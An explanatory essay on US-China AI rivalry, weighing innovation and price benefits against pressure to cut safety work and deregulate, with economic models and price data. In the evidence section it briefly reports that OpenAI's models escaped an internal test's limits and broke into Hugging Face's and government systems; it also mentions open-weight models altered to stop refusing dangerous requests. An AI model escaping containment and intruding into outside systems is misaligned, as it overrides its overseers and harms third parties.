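# Does US-China competition in AI help or harm? The innovation argument, the safety argument and the risk of a deregulatory race

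## The rivalry and the two ways of reading it

American and Chinese companies are well ahead of all others in building the most capable artificial intelligence systems, and both governments want their own side to lead. People disagree about whether this rivalry does any good. Its defenders say it speeds innovation and lowers prices, and that regulation would lose these gains. Its critics say it pushes developers to spend too little on safety and gives governments a reason to drop rules they would otherwise keep.

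### Who competes, and over what

The most important American companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which compete with one another as well as with companies abroad. The Chinese companies include large technology firms with older businesses to fall back on, such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and start-ups such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. The start-ups can be small by American standards. DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, as Qian points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*.

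The two governments approach the rivalry differently. The US government limits Chinese access to advanced chips and promotes American products abroad. *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the secretary of state told American diplomats to advertise the country's AI as the best available and to describe attempts to build rival systems from scratch as a waste of money. The Chinese government reviews models for safety and content before their release. In July 2026 it also launched an international AI organisation in Shanghai with 29 founding members, none of them a major Western democracy.

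A country can be ahead in one part of this contest and behind in another. Model quality gets the most attention, and by one common estimate the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by about seven months. The countries also compete over inputs, such as chips, electricity, data and trained people, and over adoption, meaning whose systems businesses and foreign countries end up using. Qian complains that American commentators bundle these together, so that a Chinese strength anywhere counts as a sign that China is about to win. Electricity is her clearest example. China generates about twice as much as the United States, but industry uses almost two thirds of what China consumes, and spare power is of little use to a developer that lacks the advanced chips to run on it.

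Military use is the remaining part of the rivalry and the hardest to observe. An analyst at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the Chinese army wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. The US treasury secretary has said that the US and Chinese presidents agreed in November 2026 to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from their talks contains the agreement.

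### The terms of the dispute

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given date. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines "general-purpose" as able to do many kinds of task in many settings. The definition of a frontier model is relative, so a model loses that status when newer models overtake it. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) counts any model that matches or exceeds the most advanced ones, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also sets no fixed threshold for size or training effort. Legislators tend to want a threshold that a court can apply. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, for example, covers only developers who use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model.

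Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and run AI systems. Of these, China is short of advanced chips, and American policy targets that shortage. Export controls on chips require American companies to get a licence before selling their best AI processors to Chinese buyers, or ban the sales entirely. The US government introduced sweeping controls in October 2022 and has since both loosened and tightened them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a December 2025 decision to let the chipmaker Nvidia sell one powerful chip to approved Chinese customers, and a November 2026 rule aimed at Chinese developers who rent restricted chips in data centres outside China.

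A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. The developer of an open-weight model publishes these numbers, so anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and alter it. Hajdari compares this to publishing a recipe, and a closed model to a dish that can only be ordered at the restaurant. The comparison is loose, since a developer can release the weights but keep back the data and code that produced them. Many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, and they are cheap to use. They are also easy to tamper with, and third parties already circulate versions they have altered to stop refusing dangerous requests.

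Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer puts many questions to a rival's model and trains its own to produce similar answers. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* treats this as one part of a wider habit that it calls drafting, after cyclists who save effort by riding close behind the leader. Drafting, or fast-following, also lets a developer who is a few months behind adopt methods that the leader has already paid to test, or buy the same training data later at a lower price.

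Safety investment is the money, compute, staff and delay that go into making a system less likely to cause harm. Delay is easy to forget because it appears in no budget, but a company that tests a finished model for three months before selling it gives up three months of revenue and perhaps some of its lead. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a commentary on the report by Bengio and colleagues, describes companies as now facing this choice between reaching the market quickly and testing thoroughly. Governments also invest in safety, in very different amounts. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a Slovenian newspaper article, puts the annual budget of the main American centre for testing AI at 15 million dollars and that of its British counterpart at nearly 90 million.

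Pacing means deliberately advancing AI capability more slowly than is technically possible, so that safety work can keep up. It is a larger step than delaying a release. As ChinaTalk notes, a company that keeps building at full speed but holds back its finished models is not pacing, though people often confuse the two in public debate.

### Three things that "deregulation" can mean

A legislature can repeal or weaken an existing rule. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in May 2026 with a lighter one based on giving notice. The privacy group EPIC objected that the new law leaves out "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

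A government can also decline to make a rule. No federal law requires American developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, and Delo notes that bills to require it have stalled in Congress.

A higher level of government can stop a lower one from making rules, which American lawyers call preemption. In 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a larger bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The president then ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

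These acts call for different kinds of proof. Anyone can check a repeal by comparing the old text with the new one. When no rule was ever written, the only evidence is the stalled bills, and anyone who blames the rivalry with China has to argue that Congress would have legislated without it. Whether preemption is deregulation depends on what replaces the state laws. One version of the FRONTIER Act would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one, which would raise the minimum standard. A ban on state rules with no federal replacement would leave developers under little more than general law.

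A deregulatory race also depends on motive. It exists only where governments weaken or withhold rules because they fear that a rival jurisdiction's lighter rules will give it an advantage. But people can argue for or against federal preemption of state AI laws without any view about China. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a debate in which the head of a technology trade group said that conflicting state requirements burden companies that operate nationwide, especially small ones. A Utah legislator replied that states are where new rules get tried out, and that even a three-year freeze on them is too long in a field that changes so quickly.

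### The techno-optimist reading

On the techno-optimist reading, the rivalry is good on balance and regulation would sacrifice its benefits. Companies that fear being overtaken work faster and charge less, and Chinese developers who give away capable models keep pressure on American companies that might otherwise grow complacent. The resulting progress is valuable for medicine, science and ordinary productivity as well as for national defence. Rules slow it down because compliance takes staff and time, and because lawmakers cannot foresee what rules future systems will need. China will not wait if the United States slows itself, so the technology will arrive anyway, and an authoritarian government will have more say over how people use it.

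Speaking in Shenzhen in November 2026, President Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, according to VOA. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that he also warned at the same meetings that regulation could hamper innovation. Two months earlier, a reporter had asked him whether the industry should slow down or face tighter rules, and he answered that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way. This account comes from Chen's *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper that draws on a Reuters report.

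### The sceptical reading

On the sceptical reading, the rivalry reduces safety investment and weakens regulation by more than its benefits justify. Developers gain by being first, and careful testing takes time, so those who test less have an advantage. If a system causes an accident or helps a criminal, much of the damage falls on people in both countries who had no part in building it. Each developer therefore spends less on safety than all of them together would want. Similarly, a government worried about its industry's position regulates less strictly, which gives the rival government a reason to do the same.

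As early as 2017, Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic, warned that a US-China race could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen". The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* quotes the warning to criticise his later support for keeping China behind.

Other sceptics accept less of the story, and think the harm comes from believing in a race, whether or not there is one. Qian doubts that China is close to overtaking the United States, and fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against controlling the speed of development. Sacks argues in *ما لم يفهمه الغرب عن سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي في الصين* (roughly, "What the West has not understood about AI safety in China") that Western commentators say China cares only about protecting the Communist Party, and that others then use this as a pretext for blocking safeguards in the United States.

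### Where the readings overlap

One can believe that competition lowers both prices and safety. The two effects may even have the same cause, since a company losing customers to a cheaper Chinese model has less to spend on anything that does not win them back. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, a group that campaigns against monopoly, comes close to holding both views. He told Tom's Hardware, for its article *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, that many people in American AI companies sincerely believe in the dangers they describe. He also thinks that cheap open-weight rivals threaten these companies' business, and he does not want a "safety cartel" in which those companies decide who may compete.

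Amodei's present position also draws on both readings. He wants American developers to pace themselves, and he wants the lead over China to be as large as possible so that they can. University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) takes a different middle position, arguing that the two countries can make the race safer even though they cannot slow it. Safety also does not have to slow progress. Bengio and colleagues point out that misuse and malfunctions can destroy trust and so reduce adoption, in which case some safety investment would pay for itself.

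One could also reject both readings. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would race each other just as hard without Chinese competitors, the rivalry between the countries causes neither the benefits nor the harms attributed to it.

### What would count as evidence

Each reading is a series of separate claims, so evidence for one claim may not support the next. For example, falling prices alone do not show that rivalry with China lowers them, because better chips and methods lower them too. Supporting the optimistic reading requires cases in which American companies cut prices or brought releases forward in response to Chinese price cuts or releases.

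One estimate gives weak support to the claim that rules slow progress. The trade group CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. As Broadband Breakfast observes, the figure rests on the group's own assumptions. A comparison of what developers released under heavier and lighter rules would be better evidence.

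Most of the optimist's case against regulation depends on the claim that America will lose to China if it slows down. Fast-following makes this less obvious. Suppose that learning from American models gives Chinese developers six months of progress. If American companies hold their new models back for an extra six months, ChinaTalk argues, their Chinese competitors lose about six months of material to learn from, and the balance may hardly change. The sceptics would have the stronger argument here if Chinese progress slowed when American developers delayed their releases or shut off distillation, and the optimists would if it continued at the same rate.

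If developers shortened testing or took staff and compute from safety teams when a rival drew close, that would be good evidence that speed crowds out safety. Developers holding back a profitable model while a competitor gained on them would be evidence against it. The claim that harm is shared is easier to support. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped the limits of an internal test and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Tom's Hardware reports that government systems in Australia and Canada were also affected. None of those affected had any say in how carefully OpenAI ran its tests.

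The last claim, that governments copy each other's laxity, needs an example of a government that loosened its rules and gave its rival as the reason. Trump's answer about staying ahead of China is evidence of that motive on the American side. The claim fits China less well. Sacks describes binding Chinese rules that require companies to register their algorithms for official review before launch, and a newer regulation on companion chatbots that worried some companies enough to pull their AI agents from app stores. If China's rules are stricter in these areas, American deregulation there cannot be a response to Chinese leniency, though it could be a response to a mistaken belief that China is lenient.

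## What kind of race it is, if it is one

People who talk about an AI race with China rarely say what kind of race they mean. They may mean a contest that someone wins once and for all, a military build-up, a hunt for the next invention, or companies competing for customers. Speed matters much more in some of these than in others, so an argument that holds for one can fail for the others.

### Four meanings of the word

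In a race to a finish line, one country builds a system so powerful that nobody can afterwards take away its lead, which strategists call a decisive strategic advantage. According to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, the dominant view in Washington is that this advantage will go to whoever first reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Such a race is zero-sum. The country that comes second gains nothing, and it ends up worse off if the winner uses its power against it.

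An arms race has no fixed end, so winning means having the stronger forces for the time being. Second place can still be very valuable, because a country needs only enough weapons to deter an attack. One side's gain in relative power is the other's loss, but both can lose by spending heavily for no extra security or by going to war.

The standard example of an innovation race is the patent race. Several companies look for the same drug, and the first to patent it gets the sole right to sell it for some years. The runner-up may get nothing for the money it spent, but the public still gets a drug, perhaps sooner than it would have without the race.

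In ordinary market competition, winning is a matter of degree. The second or fifth company can make good money, and customers benefit from the rivalry. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, was close to this meaning when he said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's" (quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*).

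The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan mixes these meanings. It says whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will gain economic and military benefits, and it compares the contest to the space race.

How fast companies are moving does not settle which meaning applies. Grace (2026) points out in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that people can race even when the situation does not reward it. She imagines cities hurrying to pull wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or enemy soldiers.

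### Is there a finish line?

The usual reason for expecting one is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems become good enough at AI research to build better successors, which then do the research better still. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that the early stages may already be visible, given how much AI engineering now relies on coding agents. It also cites a forecast that AI could produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. At that pace, a country seven months behind would be behind by almost six years of progress at today's rate.

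However, the follower would speed up too, seven months later. Suppose both countries make the same progress, seven months apart. If progress slows as the easy improvements run out, the gap in capability shrinks. If capability doubles every seven months, the leader is always twice as capable. The leader pulls further ahead in relative terms only if each doubling comes faster than the one before. The race has a finish line only if growth accelerates in this way, or if the leader gains an advantage useful enough to stop its rival within the seven months.

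Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, doubt that either will happen. The two American law professors, whose essay appeared on the website Lawfare in May, argue that AI has no finish line. The moon landing ended the space race, but countries can keep adding dangerous military AI capabilities indefinitely. A temporary lead becomes permanent only if the leader conquers its rival, destroys the rival's ability to do AI research or threatens it into lasting submission. They argue that if American policymakers want that, they should say so openly.

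Next they argue that leads do not last, because knowledge leaks. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, and kept the methods secret. Competitors still learned from the release that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, also spreads capability. Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax conducted more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Arbel and Tokson expect espionage to spread knowledge too, so an American sprint would also speed up China's progress.

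Arbel and Tokson say that AI has few network effects in the commercial market. Network effects make a product more useful as more people use it, which helps the first company keep its customers. Users switch AI models for price or reliability, and companies trade places in the rankings every month. Arbel and Tokson admit there are strong arguments on both sides about whether a company could still build a lasting advantage.

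They treat recursive self-improvement as the strongest argument for a durable lead, but they also doubt it. Most technologies bring diminishing returns, and each further improvement in language models has so far taken a multiple of the previous effort. Hardware and electricity would eventually limit progress, and China might do better there. But China's shortage of chips weakens the point about electricity.

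They conclude that an American lead is worth having, but only in the way that a lead in any other global industry is. Wanting that lead is no reason to stop weighing the costs and benefits of regulation.

The best answer to Arbel and Tokson is that a lead matters even though the race has no finish line. *China won't win the AI race*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that people who rule out a decisive advantage but expect gradual economic, military and industrial gains may see even more reason to race. On that view, every month of lead has some value, whoever is ahead ten years later. A few months could matter a lot if one side could break into networks that the other had not yet learned to defend. Arbel and Tokson can reply that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is the right way to weigh gradual gains. That reply defeats the claim that America must win whatever the consequences, but it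 leaves open how much America should give up to move faster.

The argument about leaks also has a gap, because advanced AI depends on advanced chips and China cannot buy the EUV lithography machines that print the finest circuits on them. Arbel and Tokson concede that leads in EUV lithography and stealth aircraft have lasted for decades. Those leads rest on factories, capital and know-how that is hard to write down, whereas AI advances spread through papers and departing staff. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution who testified to a House committee in April, said that the United States would hold "the decisive advantage" if everything depended on compute and AGI. The four largest American cloud companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, compared with Alibaba's $53 billion over three years.

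But Chan also found that the best Chinese models trailed by only several months or somewhat more, which fits Arbel and Tokson's account better than its rival. If the lag grew as the spending gap built up, that would count against their account.

### Is it an arms race?

American politicians often call AI competition with China an arms race. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a House Republican who told a hearing that "we are in an arms race with China for artificial intelligence". The label fits military AI fairly well. Russia and Ukraine already use drones that can identify and destroy targets without a person's explicit permission. The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, has ordered AI into various military systems and argued that moving too slowly is riskier than using imperfectly aligned AI, meaning AI that does not reliably do what people intend. The Pentagon's AI budget request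 rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, while defence contractors warned Congress about China.

The highest stakes are nuclear. Rendall and colleagues describe fears that advanced AI could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence, so that a country could no longer count on retaliating. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat such attempts, even by a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human. Arbel and Tokson add that many Chinese nuclear systems are not on any network. Rendall and colleagues reply that even an unfounded fear could make governments quick to fire in a crisis. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so both sides could go to war expecting to win.

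The argument against calling the competition an arms race is that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile. Transformer reports that China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Electricity changed warfare too, but people don't describe the wiring of homes and factories as an arms race.

Several signs of an arms race were also missing in 2025. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), an earlier paper by two of Rendall's co-authors, notes that governments were investing relatively little in cutting-edge AI, that researchers still moved between countries, and that many frontier models had open weights. Chips are an exception, because there each side is responding to the other. Chan describes China's effort to build its own chip industry as "Manhattan Project-like" and says that American restrictions greatly accelerated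 it.

"Arms race" describes the two armed forces, and increasingly the chip industries, better than it describes the business of selling chatbots and coding tools. But the same model can serve both a military and a software company. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects papers that propose new institutions, including an "AI cartel", partly to keep military and civilian uses apart.

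A patent race is a poor match for AI competition, because nobody won an exclusive right to reasoning models, and DeepSeek's R1 followed OpenAI's o1 within months. Market competition is much closer to what AI companies do from day to day, but most of the leading competitors are American. A critic quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) goes further and says that the only actual race to AGI is among American companies.

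### What each country says it is pursuing

The leading American companies say they want to build AGI, and The Wire China puts their combined investment in the hundreds of billions of dollars. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a government programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build it first. President Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Not all of his advisers have believed in the goal of reaching AGI first. Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and David Sacks defined winning in terms of exports.

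Chan told the committee that Chinese policymakers aim instead to use AI across manufacturing, health care, research and government services, and that China's industry is running "several different AI races", in efficiency, adoption and robotics. China's policy documents support his account. Transformer finds no mention of AGI or superintelligence in the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy. The five-year plan of March 2026 does mention general AI, but promises only to "explore development paths" towards it. The government also hasn't gathered the country's compute in one place, which a serious state project to build AGI would probably require.

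Kulacki (2025), in *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, similarly describes hundreds of smaller Chinese companies competing to sell products that are useful now. His account relies heavily on one unnamed Chinese expert at a meeting in Tokyo, so it adds less evidence than the official plans do. The same expert said that the big Chinese companies are also pursuing AGI.

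The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all expressed that ambition, but their companies have less money than their American rivals. Zhipu raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. Some prominent Chinese scientists doubt that making language models larger will lead to AGI, and think an AI will need a body that acts in the physical world to get there.

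It is hard to tell how much of this restraint is preference. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on scale would make no sense for Chinese companies because they have fewer chips and less capital. If scarcity explains their choices, a large supply of chips might change them. Public documents are also limited evidence, since a government with a secret AGI project would be unlikely to mention it in a five-year plan.

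### Whether talk of a race can start one

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, examined the dangers of both race talk and an actual race. They accepted that the talk reflected real changes, including China's ambitious national goals and companies' competition for scarce researchers. But they feared it would encourage people to cut corners on safety and governance, or make conflict more likely, and they looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) later cited their paper in arguing that the mere story of a race makes precautions less likely, because people come to see them as impediments.

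Talk of a race could also start one. In Arbel and Tokson's account, one government invests more because it thinks it is in a race, the other takes the investment as a sign of hostile intent and does the same, and each round looks like further proof that the race was real. *Against racing to AGI* concludes from this that if China is not racing yet, an American sprint might make it start.

There is some evidence of this, but little of it isolates the effect of words. At a 2025 conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant complained that the American plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things harder for people in China who wanted safety guardrails. That is only one person's remark, and export controls on chips are a better example. Transformer traces them partly to the belief that whoever reached AGI first would dominate irreversibly, and China responded by accelerating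 its chip programme. But China was responding to the controls, and might have done so whatever reasons Washington gave.

Ó hÉigeartaigh has since become more doubtful that China is in such a race. *Against racing to AGI* reports that he found no support for the idea in Chinese public statements or in the available evidence on investment. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In April 2026 he and three co-authors published a paper on how American technology companies have used the story to seek military partnerships and lighter regulation. In an article for Transformer, one of those co-authors recounts how Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later decided that this was a sales pitch. A commercial motive is a reason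 to check such a warning, but companies can also profit from warnings that are true.

### Sceptics who believe in the race and sceptics who do not

Critics of the rivalry disagree about whether there is a race. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, sees two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, limited only by money and physics. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) also describes a corporate race and a military one, and compares them to the nuclear arms race. Taking part may serve each competitor in the short term while leaving everyone worse off. Arbel and Tokson deny that there is a race to win, and Ó hÉigeartaigh denies that China is in the race Americans describe. Rendall and colleagues see no clear sign that China is racing to superintelligence, but think it may feel compelled to if Americans keep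 insisting that it already is.

The disagreement affects what governments should do. If Ferguson is right, a country that slows down alone may suffer for it, and rules are safe for either superpower only if they bind both. If Arbel and Tokson are right, the United States can regulate its own developers now and lose little. Proof of a secret Chinese project to build AGI would make Ferguson's warning more urgent and badly weaken the case for regulating alone.

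## Whether rivalry speeds innovation and lowers prices

If AI is mostly a commercial contest, its central question is whether competition makes companies more inventive. Economists have studied this question since the 1940s. They broadly agree that competition lowers prices in the short run, but its effect on innovation is harder to predict because it changes both what a company earns now and what it would earn after inventing something better.

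### Schumpeter, Arrow and the inverted U

Joseph Schumpeter argued in 1943 that tough competition discourages innovation. A company will pay for research only if it can sell the result at a good price for a while. If competitors immediately copy the invention and undercut the inventor, the inventor never recovers the cost of the research.

Kenneth Arrow showed in 1962 that monopoly can also discourage innovation. If a new product would earn $10 million a year, a newcomer who invents it gains the full $10 million. A monopolist already earning $7 million from the old product gains only $3 million, because the new product replaces the old one.

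*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) combined the two ideas. In its model, each industry has two companies, which are either level or one step apart. Suppose the leader earns 10 and the laggard earns nothing, while level companies earn 4 each if competition is mild and 1 each if it is fierce. A level company then gains 6 by pulling ahead under mild competition and 9 under fierce competition, so fierce competition encourages it to innovate. A laggard gains 4 by drawing level under mild competition but only 1 under fierce competition, so fierce competition gives it less reason to innovate.

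Innovation can rise with competition and then fall, forming an upside-down U on a graph. When competition is mild, companies with similar technology innovate slowly and stay level for a long time, so a little more competition spurs them to innovate. When competition is fierce, one company soon pulls ahead and the other has little reason to catch up. Industries then spend most of their time in this uneven state, where more competition reduces innovation further.

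The result depends heavily on how easily laggards can copy. Let π be the leader's profit, Δ the fraction of it that a company level with its rival gains by pulling ahead, and h the rate at which laggards catch up by copying alone. A level company's research effort is then n = √(h² + 2Δπ) − h, and a laggard's is √(h² + n² + 2π) − h − n. In the example, Δ rises from 0.6 to 0.9 as competition becomes fierce. Without any copying, this raises level companies' research effort by 22%, cuts laggards' by 12%, and lowers the industry's overall rate of innovation by about 6%. If copying closes gaps about twice as fast as the laggard's own research did under mild competition, the same rise in Δ increases overall innovation by more than a fifth, because copying keeps companies level and level companies do more research when competition is fiercer.

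Aghion and colleagues tested the theory on 311 companies listed in London between 1973 and 1994. They measured innovation by counting patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often, and competition by how thin profit margins were. Innovation peaked where margins were about 5% of sales. The pattern remained when they looked at changes in competition caused by privatisation, European market integration and competition rulings, which had little to do with how inventive an industry was.

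Griffith and Van Reenen (2021) review the later tests in *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*. They think the inverted U has held up reasonably well and that more competition has usually meant more innovation. But three of the studies they describe should make optimists about AI more cautious.

European companies that faced more Chinese imports from the mid-1990s onwards took out more patents, while American companies in a similar position took out fewer, possibly because American markets were already so competitive that extra pressure discouraged innovation more than it encouraged it. Imported manufactured goods are only a rough guide to AI, but the American AI market also has several companies competing for the lead.

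Another study simulated the market for computer processors without AMD, Intel's main rival. In the simulation, Intel innovated about 4% faster alone, but customers were better off with AMD because it kept prices down. Lower prices are therefore weak evidence of faster innovation.

A study of hard-disk makers found that innovation rose as the number of companies went from one to two and from two to three. The effect of adding more companies after that was unclear. Three American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, already compete in AI, so if the AI industry resembles the hard-disk industry, Chinese competitors may do little to speed up innovation.

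### What this implies for AI

The leading American companies often overtake one another, so they resemble the level companies in the model. They would have strong reasons to innovate even if China had no AI industry. The Chinese companies are a few months behind, which makes them closer to laggards, but they have good opportunities to copy.

Optimists can still argue that the Chinese companies matter because they push American companies to keep improving. Once a free Chinese model can do what an American company was selling six months earlier, the older American product earns much less. The American company then needs a better product, which it can charge well for until the next Chinese release. Aghion and colleagues describe this as escaping competition.

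Schumpeter's worry applies here. Developers have to earn back each new model's training cost before cheap imitations arrive. If that cost rises while the time to recover it shrinks, investors may eventually stop funding new models. They haven't stopped yet, but they may be investing partly in the hope of a decisive lead, a motive that ordinary competition theory doesn't cover.

### When a race is too fast

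In some economic models, competition can also make companies innovate too fast. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, modelled a patent race in which each company pays for research and finishes at a random date, which tends to be earlier the more it spends.

Suppose one team would need four years on average to produce an invention. If two equally good teams work independently, the first success comes after two years on average, and with four teams it comes after one. The second team therefore saves two years, while the third and fourth together save only one, though each costs as much as the second. In Loury's model, each company spends a little less as more rivals join, but the invention still arrives sooner.

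The companies waste money in two ways. Each ignores that its spending reduces the others' chances of winning, so each spends more than would be best for all of them together. New companies also keep entering as long as they expect a profit, until they have used up most or all of the gain. Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz similarly concluded in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D* (1980) that competition in research can push innovation past the socially best level. They added that companies in a hurry may take too few risks, with too many choosing a quick and familiar approach.

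Duplicated research can be worthwhile. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* argues that when nobody knows which project will succeed, society benefits from having several under way. The benefit is largest when the projects differ. American and Chinese companies mostly train large language models in similar ways, so much of their work overlaps. Chinese work on robots, and on getting more out of fewer chips, adds some variety.

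Loury also leaves out benefits to people other than the winner, and the evidence on these favours the optimists. Griffith and Van Reenen report that most studies find gains to others from a company's research large enough that companies generally do too little of it. That finding comes from ordinary industries and doesn't account for danger to outsiders, which could make even a cheap and productive race too fast.

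### What has happened to prices

Developers usually charge business customers by the token, which is a word or part of a word. In 2024 a16z, a venture capital firm, calculated that the price of performance equal to GPT-3's had fallen a thousandfold in three years, from $60 per million tokens in November 2021 to 6 cents. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 a year. The steepest falls were the most recent, so Epoch AI was unsure whether they would last.

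Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found a slower fall in prices, about 5- to 10-fold a year. They measured the cost of completing a whole test, which can fall more slowly than the price per token because newer "reasoning" models write out long workings before they answer and so can use many more tokens. Their data also start in April 2024 and miss the early years, when prices may have been falling unusually fast.

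They also found that the best available model became more expensive to run, with the cost of getting the top score on their tests rising by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. Both trends can hold at once. If computing gets 10 times cheaper but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much of it, the new top score costs 10 times as much. On the science questions, about half the apparent progress was associated with higher spending per test.

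*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found a similar split in list prices. The price of the cheapest class of models halved about every 13 months, while prices for flagship models showed no clear trend. Customers satisfied with last year's capabilities have therefore gained far more than those who need the most capable models.

Open weights could produce this pattern. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, any company with suitable chips can sell access to it. These companies compete until the price is close to the cost of running the model, so closed developers can't charge much more for an equally good model. They can still charge much more for abilities that only the best closed models have. Gundlach and colleagues found that in November 2025 open-weight models were the best value at low and middle prices, while closed models had most of the highest scores.

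### How much of the fall is China's doing

Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the effect of competition from that of better chips and algorithms by comparing open-weight models with all models. They reasoned that open-weight prices should already be near cost, so if prices across all models fall faster, shrinking profit margins probably explain the difference. They estimated the contribution of chips from separate data on hardware prices. Each number below is the factor by which one cause cut the price of achieving a given score per year. Multiplying the factors gives the total yearly reduction.

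| Cause | Science questions | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Shrinking profit margins | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Total | 5.3 | 11.7 |

Algorithms contributed most on both tests. The figures for margins are very uncertain. On the science questions, the plausible range is 2.4 to 11.5 for the total and 2.2 to 9.6 for open-weight models alone. These ranges overlap so much that competition may have had no effect on margins there.

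Even with exact numbers, the study couldn't isolate the effect of Chinese competition, because it doesn't divide competitors by country. Margins also shrink when Google undercuts OpenAI. A small figure for margins doesn't prove that rivalry matters little, because rivalry can also produce better algorithms. If DeepSeek finds a cheaper method because it is struggling to catch up, the saving appears in the table under algorithms.

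"Algorithms" here also includes distillation, and developers can make a model cheaper to run by spending more on its training. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), using 10 to 100 times more computing in training can reduce the computing needed to run a model by a factor of about 10. Some of the fall in price therefore comes from developers shifting costs from running models to training them.

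Epoch AI's price data show more directly that American companies did most of the price-cutting up to February 2025. The data list 119 cases of a model offering the lowest price so far for some level of performance, though the same models often recur under different tests. DeepSeek accounts for three cases and the French company Mistral for four. All the others are American, including 15 from Meta's open-weight Llama models, so much of the price pressure from open-weight models came from Meta.

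This count may understate DeepSeek's influence, because a company can force prices down without ever being the cheapest. DeepSeek was certainly cheap in 2024. *Higher Performance, Lower Prices* lists its V2 model at 14 cents per million input tokens and 28 cents per million output tokens, against $30 and $60 for GPT-4. GPT-4 was an old model by then, so the comparison exaggerates DeepSeek's price advantage. *How Fast Is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference*, a post on LessWrong, suggests that cheap open models may have pushed down the prices of new closed ones around May 2024, though those open models included American ones.

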